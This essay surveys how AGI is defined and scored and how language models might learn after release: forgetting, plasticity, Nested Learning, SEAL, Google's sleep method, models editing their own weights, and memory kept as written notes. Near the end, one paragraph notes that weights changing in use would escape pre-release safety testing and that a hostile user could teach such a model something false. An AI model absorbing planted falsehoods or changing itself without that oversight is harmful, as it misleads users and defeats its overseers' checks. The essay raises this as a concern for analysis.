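The jump from 0% to 39% is hard to take seriously, because a model that retains 1% of what it should is barely more useful than one that retains nothing. A strict average is also very sensitive to how the researcher divides up the abilities. CHC has a broad factor that covers both storage and retrieval, as Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters*. Merging the two, as in the last row, gives GPT-5 20% for memory and removes the zero, although the model is the same.

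Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a whole family of averages so as not to depend on one. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (The calculation starts from 58% for GPT-5, not 57%, and replaces zeros with one millionth, which is why Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5.)

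Fourati argues that these figures are more realistic because they are closer to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on another difficult benchmark. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no common scale. When Fourati applied the same method to 17 published benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, more than twice its 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The 67% is also not evidence that Gemini was closer to AGI than GPT-5, because the 17 benchmarks cover different abilities from those GPT-5 was scored on.

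Suppose a profoundly deaf woman scores zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else. Her arithmetic mean is 90%, her score by Fourati's method is under 40%, and her geometric mean is 0%. Nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. An average that heavily penalizes one low score makes sense only where losing that ability severely impairs the others, and researchers would have to show this for each ability on the list. The case is stronger for memory than for hearing, because so much skilled work depends on what a person has learned, but someone with severe amnesia may still reason and converse well.

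### Unequal weights and delayed tests

Reynolds objects to giving every ability the same weight. The proposed weights are based mostly on how closely each ability is related to *g* in people (60 to 90% of the weight), and otherwise on a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. In an illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and literacy 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

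With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%. This is odd, because Reynolds argues that a system unable to retain anything lacks an essential part of intelligence, yet the weights reduce the penalty for it. Data about people may be a poor guide here, because almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so correlations among their scores provide little evidence about what happens to a mind that can't.

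Reynolds's proposal for testing memory directly is more convincing. A tester teaches the system something it doesn't already know, checks that it has learned it, and tests it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The score is the proportion of its original performance that the system retains, averaged over items and delays. Reynolds suggests, as a rough guide, that people might retain 85% after a day and 70% after a week. However, the test allows no tools or saved context, so a system that kept excellent notes would fail.

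The same paper describes a hypothetical model whose reasoning score falls from 70% to 30% on a retest with similar problems a day later. This could happen if the first score depended on material in the context window, but the delay alone wouldn't cause it, because a model with frozen weights doesn't lose skills over time. Delayed tests are useful for measuring whether a system keeps what someone has just taught it, but they add little to a test of skills it acquired in training. Reynolds reports no results from real systems, so how much current models would retain is unknown.

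### Leaving out motivation and autonomy

None of the ten abilities is a motivation, and the tester supplies the goal even in the planning tests. Hendrycks and colleagues put AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself in a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", which might arrive before or after AGI.

It is reasonable to define an ability without reference to motivation. A mathematician who has lost all interest in mathematics can still do it, and a test of her ability should give her full marks. The omission matters more when people use the score to predict how a system will perform at work, because a good employee notices problems that nobody has mentioned and finds out what she needs to know. The ten-ability test would not detect a lack of curiosity in a system that learned well from whatever the tester showed it.

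DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale also judges what a system can do, not how it does it, according to *Defining AI Agents*. Under this scale, a general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask a person for clarification, but it does not need a body. A separate scale for autonomy describes how people and the system work together. Aguilera Briones rates the framework highly for making the role of autonomy clear, but observes that choosing the benchmarks, certifying results and revising the rules all remain tied to DeepMind.

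*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that definitions of this kind give engineers no guidance on what to build, because they leave out the internal design that makes a system intelligent. That is a fair complaint about their usefulness to engineers, but it doesn't show that the definitions are wrong. A definition of a fast car can be correct without explaining how to build the engine.

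Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, tries to supply what performance definitions omit. Drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, Bakshi proposes 23 structural constraints on any general intelligence and examines six in detail:

- connecting symbols to the things they stand for
- reasoning about causes
- having a body
- passing on culture
- taking part in institutions
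- understanding other agents' incentives

Bakshi's main claim is that none of these reduces to another, so progress on one need not bring progress on the rest.

Curiosity, emotion and self-formed goals are among the other 17 constraints, and Bakshi leaves open whether a general system needs any of them. Curiosity may be just one way to get a system to explore, and a system without emotions may simply have different strengths and weaknesses. Leaving the question open is sensible, but it conflicts with the paper's rule that a constraint belongs on the list only if every general intelligence would need it. Bakshi acknowledges that human intelligence is the only example available, which makes it hard to tell a real requirement from a human peculiarity.

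The paper makes five testable predictions. One is that progress in connecting symbols to the world will not carry over to causal reasoning. Bakshi would count it as evidence against this prediction if the two had a correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within a year. None of the five is about curiosity, emotion or self-formed goals, so even if all came true, they would not show that Hendrycks and colleagues were wrong to leave motivation out.

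### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Four months after the ten-ability scores appeared, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the commentary that Salvaggio criticized as circular. The four academics, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, answer yes. They begin with Turing's imitation game, which they think a language model has now passed, citing a result from March 2025. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In their view, people resist this conclusion because they confuse separate questions, make unfair comparisons and treat human intelligence as the only kind.

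GPT-5's score of 57% does not refute Chen and colleagues, who warn against human-centred standards. Hendrycks and colleagues require the full set of an educated adult's abilities, and their test is certainly human-centred, since it deducts marks for poor musical judgement. This objection is less persuasive for memory, which an AI bookkeeper would need whether or not it resembled a person.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. He distinguishes what intelligence is from how anyone could tell that something has it. Passing a test bears on how we could tell, but it settles what intelligence is only for someone who already accepts that intelligence consists in behaving the right way.

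Feser's distinction between behaviour and intelligence is sound, but a weaker version of the argument is that behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence. People rely on this evidence when they judge one another, but they also know that other people have brains like their own. They don't have that reason to trust the evidence when they judge a machine. The difference matters little under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is only about work, but it matters a good deal if AGI means a system with a mind like ours.

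### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists trust a short memory or reasoning test partly because they know what else its scores predict in people. Someone who can follow a complicated argument, for example, can usually remember having read it. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern, since it scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. A high score on one test is therefore a much less reliable guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's.

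Models' scores tend to rise together to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many AI abilities correlate closely with the amount of computing used in pretraining. But this could happen simply because companies that spend more on training improve many skills at once, so it does not show that the skills depend on one another as they seem to in people. Bakshi adds that many models share training data and design features, which makes correlations between their scores harder to interpret.

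A test designed for humans can measure something different in a model. For example, a person's slow reaction time is evidence about that person, but a model's may depend on its hardware, on how many other customers are using it, or on a setting that makes it reason for longer. An engineer could therefore raise the model's speed score without making it any better at thinking.

The evidence on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, is another reason to be cautious about such scores. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero out of 2 for it. Yet Bakshi describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tasks in a large set of theory-of-mind tests, and another from the same year in which language models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions. An adult who understands that Mary can't know about mouldy crisps in a sealed can usually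 still understands this when someone tells the story differently. Bakshi also cites work on "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass tests on defining a concept but have an incoherent grasp of it.

Human tests can still be useful for machines. A model that can't report what happened yesterday has a real limitation, whatever the cause. But inferring a general ability from a passed test requires separate evidence. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts to measure progress lack robust comparisons with human performance. Reynolds proposes checking whether scores predict anything outside the test by comparing systems with similar total scores but different stability over six months of real use. Reynolds accepts that if the more stable systems did no better at long tasks, measuring stability would add nothing to the original score.

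## Learning that continues after a model is released

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, as expected of a model tested alone with frozen weights. A system capable of continual learning would keep acquiring knowledge and skills throughout its use without losing old ones. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static", with knowledge that stops at a fixed date.

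Developers could easily change the model's weights by running the training procedure again on every conversation, but it is hard to change them thousands of times without damaging the model.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add, and described the results in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 6 and 8 + 1, until it got them all right, then on the 17 sums that include a two, testing it on both sets as they went. The network learned the twos easily, but after a single round of practice on them it could no longer answer the ones properly, unlike a child, who can move on to the twos without forgetting the ones.

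This is catastrophic forgetting, and it still affects modern networks. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) write in *Introducing Nested Learning* that it often happens when engineers simply keep updating a model with new data.

This happens because a network doesn't store each fact in a separate place. The same weights contribute to many sums, and each training step shifts them to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples are all twos, the measured error doesn't include any damage the shift does to the ones. Engineers normally avoid this by shuffling the training data so that every kind of example keeps appearing. A model that learned from use would get its examples in whatever order its users supplied them, perhaps a month of tax questions followed by none for a year.

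One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This works, but it requires storing the old data and training on it again, which could involve a great deal of text for a large language model.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proposed a method that doesn't need the old data, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task. When a network that has learned task A starts on task B, training minimizes

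*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here *L*_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. *F*ᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight. To calculate it, one measures how sharply the network's log-probabilities on task A respond to a small change in the weight, squares the result and averages over examples. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

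A network with a single weight, *w*, shows the limits of this protection. Suppose the old task's error is *w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0, and the new task's error is (*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1. With protection of strength *k*, training minimizes (*w* − 1)² + *k*·*w*². The slope of this expression, 2(*w* − 1) + 2*kw*, is zero when *w* = 1/(1 + *k*).

| Protection *k* | Weight *w* | Error on old task | Error on new task |
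|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

No value of *k* makes both errors small. Protecting the old task blocks the new one.

A second weight can remove the conflict. Suppose the new task's error is (*w* + *v* − 1)², where *v* is a weight that the old task never used. Setting *w* to 0 and *v* to 1 makes both errors zero. Elastic weight consolidation can therefore work well in a large network that still has weights earlier tasks barely depend on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used it to train one network on ten Atari games, one after another. The network retained far more than one trained without the penalty, though it did not perform as well as ten networks that had each learned one game. Over years of use, new tasks would use up more of the spare weights, and the network would come to resemble the one-weight case.

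The penalty also protects outdated knowledge along with knowledge worth keeping. If the bookkeeper's supplier starts printing the right tax code, the system should unlearn its habit of correcting the code.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, even when forgetting earlier material doesn't matter. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a network to tell two categories apart, using 600 images of each, and tested it only on new images of those two categories. They then repeated this with another pair. The network kept its weights from one pair to the next, except in the output layer, which they reset for each pair.

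With one common training set-up, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% by the 2,000th, no better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs. The later pairs were no harder, so the network had become less able to learn.

Another of their experiments compared continued training with starting again. A network learned to recognize five categories of small images, then ten, then fifteen, and so on up to 100, with the images from earlier categories kept in its training data. At first, its earlier training helped. But by the time it had all 100 categories, its accuracy was about five percentage points below that of a new network trained from scratch on the same images.

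The researchers found that several changes accompanied the decline. Many units (the network's small computing elements) had gone "dead", meaning they output zero for almost any input and no longer adjusted. The weights had grown large, and the remaining units had become less varied. A new network starts with small, random weights, which seem to help it learn, and it loses that advantage over long training.

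Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of the original randomness. The program measures how useful each unit is by multiplying the size of its output by the size of the weights leading out of it, and keeps a running average of the result. At regular intervals it resets a very small fraction of the least useful units, giving them new random input weights. It sets their output weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb the network's answers at first, and it doesn't reset new units for a while, to give them time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning well through thousands of tasks.

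A unit that has contributed little recently might still hold something the system needs once a year, so resetting it could make forgetting worse. The ImageNet experiment would not show this, because it did not include a return to an earlier pair. The networks were small image classifiers and controllers for simulated walking robots, so it is uncertain how quickly a large language model would lose plasticity.

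### Nested Learning

A network could hold some weights still, as elastic weight consolidation does, and keep replacing others, as continual backpropagation does, if its parts changed at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, the attention layers respond to every new token in the context window, but their record of a conversation disappears when the conversation ends. The feedforward layers hold what the model learned in training and never change afterward.

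Their design fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. One might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Between updates, the program adds up the corrections computed from each block's errors, then applies them all at once. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned, while the slow ones retain more. If a fast block overwrites something that a slower one still holds, the model can partly recover it.

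The researchers combined this chain with a component that learns a rule for updating itself, and called the resulting model Hope. Behrouz and Mirrokni report that Hope predicted text better than standard transformers and several recent alternatives, and was better than competing models at finding an item hidden in a long document. These results are useful, but a model could do well on both tests and still forget what it had learned after a month of other work.

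In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the earlier design postpones forgetting by passing knowledge from fast blocks to slow ones but does not increase the model's capacity. The design also stores new material without condensing it or relating it to what the model already knew.

### SEAL and self-written training data

A model may learn very little from training on a text, even when it has plenty of capacity to store what the text says. Behrouz and colleagues asked a model questions about Wikipedia passages without showing it the passages, and it answered 31.9% correctly. After they trained it on the relevant passage, it answered 33.4% correctly. Training had made the passage's own sentences more probable, which does little to help the model answer questions that ask about the same facts in a different way.

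*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called SEAL, in which the model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. A program trains a copy of the model on this material, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. If the copy improves, the original model is rewarded for what it wrote, so over many rounds it learns to write material that teaches well. In the comparison by Behrouz and colleagues, SEAL raised the score on these questions to 46.7%.

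SEAL shows that a model can learn to prepare its own training material. The method takes a lot of compute because each piece of material needs a separate training run to test whether it helps. Repeating the process can also cause catastrophic forgetting, since SEAL does little to protect the knowledge already stored in the model's weights.

### The sleep method

*Language Models Need Sleep* combines Nested Learning's blocks with an improved version of SEAL. While "awake", the model takes in text and its fast blocks adapt. During "sleep", it receives no new input and goes through two stages, consolidation and dreaming.

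Consolidation takes place just before a fast block is due to change:

1. The program calculates the block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the next slower block.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the model as it stands, and the "student" has the updated fast block and the newly activated weights.
4. It trains only the new weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
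5. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

In the fourth step, the student writes text, and the teacher's probabilities for each token serve as corrections. The student also gets the start of a passage that the teacher wrote and earns a reward if its continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's or similar wording.

Like *v* in the two-weight example, the new weights store new knowledge without disturbing the old. They also add little to the model's size. A full layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million of them, whereas a "low-rank" addition made from two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, has 65,536. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed, but a model that learned for years would presumably run out or have to start reusing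 them.

In the dreaming stage, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. A random part of the network also contributes each time, to encourage connections between unrelated subjects. The program keeps the samples that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones. As in SEAL, it then trains a separate copy of the model on each sample and rewards the samples that improve performance.

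The table gives the percentage of questions that each method answered correctly without seeing the passages.

| Method | Trained on one passage | Trained on 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Training on the text alone | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, the part that builds on SEAL, and the full method beat SEAL by two or three points. The model was trained on all 200 passages in a single run, so this test doesn't show whether it would still know the first passage after learning the other 199 one at a time.

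In a more direct test of forgetting, models learned to translate into English from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages missing from their training data. A model that relied on its context window lost most of its gains when it had to learn both. A model with three levels of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The method also beat elastic weight consolidation at sorting texts into a growing number of categories.

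Two languages are a short sequence compared with the thousands of tasks in the plasticity experiments, and some of the other evidence is even weaker. On a set of visual puzzles, the sleep method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, so the difference is less than one puzzle. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights. Search Engine Journal noted in November 2026 that Google had not said how much computing a sleep cycle takes or whether any product would use it, and that nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

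Other researchers use the same terms for different methods. *Language Models Need Sleep* by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, a separate paper with almost the same title, describes a model that periodically converts its recent context into persistent "fast weights" before clearing its short-term store. The main aim is to handle long contexts more efficiently. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses "dreaming" to mean that its Claude models review and correct their own written notes between sessions.

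### Models that edit weights directly

All of these methods use a training program to calculate the changes to the weights. In November 2026, two groups of researchers instead had language models work out the changes by examining the weights and writing code to alter them.

The first group, led by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of much smaller models. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in one small language model that tended to repeat itself endlessly. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people made such edits.

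Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, went further and had Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit itself. In each session, the model received its own weights and its marked answers to practice math problems. It could write code to inspect or change the weights and could run itself up to 20 times to see what an edit did, but the software blocked all ordinary training methods. In the main series of sessions, the researchers' program also tested each proposed edit on problems the model could not practice on, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

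Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, which it answered eight times each. Another added 4.0 points, and the third made no significant difference.

The best edit changed a single setting by the same amount in every layer of one type. After that, fewer answers hit the length limit, which had been the model's main problem. On one question, the original version had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. In an earlier session, 80.5% of its practice answers hit a tighter limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model could mostly do the mathematics but often failed to stop writing. The edit was useful, but the experiment did not test whether the same method could add a new fact or skill to a model's weights.

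The edits also did not build on one another, because each session began with the original weights. Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the rising scores come from separate attempts at the same problem. A test of continual learning would start each session from the previous session's weights and check that the earlier gains survived.

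In another experiment the researchers damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows in one of its layers with random numbers, which reduced its score to zero. Working from the damaged copy, the model identified the faulty layer and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other places. The score recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the faulty layer would have restored it to 55.0%. Versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion weights made random changes that broke them, and a version with 2 billion made no edits.

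Fan and colleagues see this as a step towards models that keep improving throughout their lifetimes. The evidence comes from one family of models and mostly from mathematics. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

### Whether any product learns this way

No leading AI company appears to have announced a general-purpose product whose weights change as customers use it. Keeping notes about users or training the next version on their conversations does not change the current model's weights.

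The nearest examples are narrower systems. In 2025 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, said it was retraining its code-suggestion model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. That model does one task and gets clear feedback each time, because the programmer either accepts the suggestion or doesn't. A general assistant rarely gets such quick and reliable feedback.

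Companies also have good reasons to keep weights frozen. They test a model before release, and if its weights change afterward, they are no longer running the version they tested. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited version for safety and approve it before use, which would be very difficult if the weights changed with each conversation. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. Deleting a false note is simple, but removing one fact from a model's weights without harming the rest is still an unsolved problem, according to Search Engine Journal. A hostile user could exploit this by teaching the model something false.

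### The argument that frozen skills are not general intelligence

Some critics argue that no system with frozen weights can be an AGI, however many skills it has. They define general intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, and argue that a large stock of existing skills can't replace this ability because the world keeps changing. For example, a frozen game-playing program might beat a professional in a match of five games. Over a hundred games, the professional might study how it plays, find a weakness and start to win, while the program would keep playing the same way. Most jobs also require some adaptation, since customers, rules and competitors all change.

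This argument works for anyone who defines AGI by the ability to learn, as Goertzel and Pennachin did, but it is too strong as a claim about what frozen systems can do. Astra's weights were frozen when it played ARC-AGI-3, yet it worked out unfamiliar games and usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The argument is stronger for learning that builds up over months. By the hundredth game, the professional benefits from having played the first 99, but a frozen model can benefit from earlier games only if something other than its weights preserves what happened in them.

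The argument also tends to conflate continual learning, which means retaining new lessons without losing earlier ones, with learning from few examples. A language model can learn to play a card game from one explanation and lose that ability when the conversation ends. Pretraining produces lasting results but takes an enormous amount of text. Neither elastic weight consolidation nor resetting unused units is designed to reduce the number of examples a network needs.

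A useful assistant needs both. Suppose the bookkeeping system updated its weights every night but needed 1,000 corrections to learn that one supplier prints the wrong tax code. If the supplier sent one invoice a month, the system would take more than 80 years to learn this. SEAL is relevant because it turns one passage into many training examples, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong, scoring 46.7%.

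### Frequent retraining as a substitute

Defenders of frozen models can reply that the product still improves, although each version stays fixed, because the company collects new data, trains a new version and replaces the old one. Behrouz and colleagues accept that retraining on a larger set of data is effective, but object that it costs too much to do often. The image experiment by Dohare and colleagues gives the defenders some support, since the network that started afresh ended up more accurate than the one that had kept learning.

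How well retraining substitutes for learning after release depends on how soon the system needs new information. If a company releases a new version every three months and each takes two months to prepare, information that arrives at a random time will take three and a half months on average to reach a released version. That is fast enough for a change in tax law that the government announces a year ahead, but much too slow for a supplier's new bank details.

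Shorter cycles would reduce the delay and eventually blur the distinction. A model that trained every night on the day's work would be learning much as it would with the sleep method. If that became affordable, whether the weights had to change *during* use would matter little for most jobs.

Private knowledge is harder to handle. The supplier's tax code is useful to one firm, which may not want the AI company to train a shared model on its accounts. The company could give each customer a small set of additional weights, like the low-rank ones in the sleep method, and retrain only those. It would then have thousands of slightly different models to test, and forgetting would still be a problem in each as the customer's corrections accumulated.

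Retraining also leaves engineers to decide which data to collect, when to train and whether the new version is good enough to release. This doesn't count against a system if AGI is defined only by the quality of its work. It matters more if "highly autonomous" means that the system must notice what it doesn't know and arrange to learn it. Such a system would need some motivation to learn as well as a way to store what it learns.

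## Whether written notes can replace learning in the weights

Instead of changing a released model's weights, AI companies can already have the model keep notes in an external memory. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. If notes work well enough, a general system may never need the weight-updating methods that researchers are developing.

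### From a correction in January to a test in June

Suppose a law firm uses an AI assistant to file documents. In January it files a contract for a client called Marsh under the date the contract arrived, and the office manager explains that Marsh wants its contracts filed by date of signature. In June another Marsh contract arrives, and nobody mentions the rule. Getting it right takes four steps:

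1. In January, the model writes a note, such as "Marsh: file contracts by date of signature".
2. The harness saves the note in a file or database.
3. In June, the harness searches its saved notes, or loads a summary of them, and puts the result into the context window with the new contract.
4. The model applies the rule in the note to the contract.

AAIF's *Agent memory* explains that different products store different things as "memory". Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, keeps files of lasting instructions. OpenAI can preserve the state of a conversation. LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents, separates the record of each conversation from a store that all conversations share. In the law firm, a correction kept only in the record of the January conversation would be no use in June.

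The search in step 3 often looks for notes similar in meaning to the current request. A program converts the request and each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It scores each note's vector **n** against the request's vector **q** by the cosine of the angle between them, **q**·**n** / (|**q**||**n**|), which is 1 when they point the same way. It then puts the few notes with the highest scores into the window.

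### How each step can fail

If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the assistant files the June contract correctly only about 81% of the time. That figure understates the harm of a failure at the first step, because without a note the assistant will misfile every later Marsh contract too.

That failure is also easy to miss. The assistant refiles the January contract, the manager is satisfied, and nobody notices that there is no note. A summary can lose the lesson too. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel complained that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

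The search may also return the wrong note. "Keane: file contracts by date of arrival" has almost the same wording as the Marsh note, and a request to file a contract resembles both. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measures this kind of interference in agents that repair code. Limiting the agent to notes from the same family of tasks raised its average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with no change to the notes. In a larger comparison of 27 task sequences, memory separated by task family scored 0.063 higher than a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory was slightly worse than adding no notes.

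Now suppose Marsh asks in April for filing by date of arrival instead. If the harness keeps both notes, the June search may return only the old one. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, argue that external memory moves the conflict between keeping old knowledge and taking in new to retrieval, where old and new experiences compete for limited room in the context window. Dating the notes would help, provided the assistant recorded the change in April.

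A note can also go out of date because the model has improved. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had spent the year painstakingly writing "skills", instructions that show its models how to do things at the company, and that a number of them now make Astra perform worse. An agent's own notes can similarly limit its progress. In *Agentic Computational Algebra* (2026), an agent solved two series of 20 related systems of equations. Its notes made it more efficient at first, but the gains soon levelled off while it was still much slower than an idealized solver. The notes had increasingly emphasized repeating the procedure that already worked.

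Some skills are hard to write down. Suppose the firm also wants the assistant to decide which of Marsh's emails are worth filing. A clerk learns this over six months from dozens of small reactions, but may be unable to give a newcomer a rule more helpful than "file the important ones."

### Brockman's scratchpad and Patel's employee

Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery thought that writing things down had made recent AI agents so useful, and asked whether that was the end state or whether AGI would be a model that learns continuously.

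Brockman said that whether memory has to be in the weights is a detail, and that the important question is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He said people would have thought two years earlier that very long context windows were necessary, but that a scratchpad with a shorter window goes "unreasonably far".

Brockman is right that a note would be enough for a job like filing contracts. But "unreasonably far" may still fall short of what an employee can do, and he gave no measurements.

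In an essay published in June 2025, Patel made the opposing case. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks. He was more bothered that they didn't improve, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. He would still hire a person over an assistant that can't do this, even though the assistant may handle many parts of the job. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

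To show why notes are not enough, he imagines teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. No set of instructions would be good enough. The comparison works well for skills like choosing Marsh's emails, but it underrates notes in general, because a language model is not a beginner at most of what it does. A professional saxophonist could use a note that the conductor likes a slower second movement, and the filing rule is that sort of note.

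Patel also observed that models improve within a session. After he rewrote several of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones became good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. This suggests that a harness that kept the original exchanges might preserve some of what a summary loses.

In a reply below the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought Patel had exaggerated how differently machines and humans learn. He argued that people notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree. He also thought that simple extra training would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that something other than learning on the job was holding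 AI back on most useful tasks. If he is right about the podcast, that supports Patel on one point, because extra training changes the weights.

Patel made a 50/50 bet that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him that the problem was important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sounded more hopeful.

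Patel (2025) added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close, presumably because such a learner could pick up the skills at work. That doesn't quite follow, because companies might still teach common skills in advance, as vocational colleges do, and leave only each employer's particular ways of working to be learned on the job.

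### AgentCL and reusable experience

Whether notes help depends partly on whether earlier work contains anything worth reusing. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that controls for this. In its "compositional" sequences, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, a programming problem might need a function that the agent wrote two problems before. The "naive" sequences don't guarantee anything to reuse. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning, and the test measures how much experience of earlier tasks improves performance on later ones.

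The researchers compared several designs of external memory, including their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable. The designs differed clearly in how well they took in new lessons on the compositional sequences, but mostly not on the naive sequences. On the naive sequences and on held-out test tasks, memory often brought only limited gains and sometimes made performance worse.

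The accuracies listed for Shu and colleagues' test include 66.7% on a compositional coding sequence and 44.5% on a naive one. The 22-point gap doesn't establish how much memory helps, because one sequence may be harder than the other. Measuring the benefit of memory requires a score for the same agent without it.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison directly. Its six sequences of tasks involve working in a codebase, querying a database, forecasting disease outbreaks, monitoring radio signals, predicting sales and playing poker. Each sequence has a hidden structure that an agent can discover from experience but could not have learned in pretraining. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each sequence for realism and for whether experience should help.

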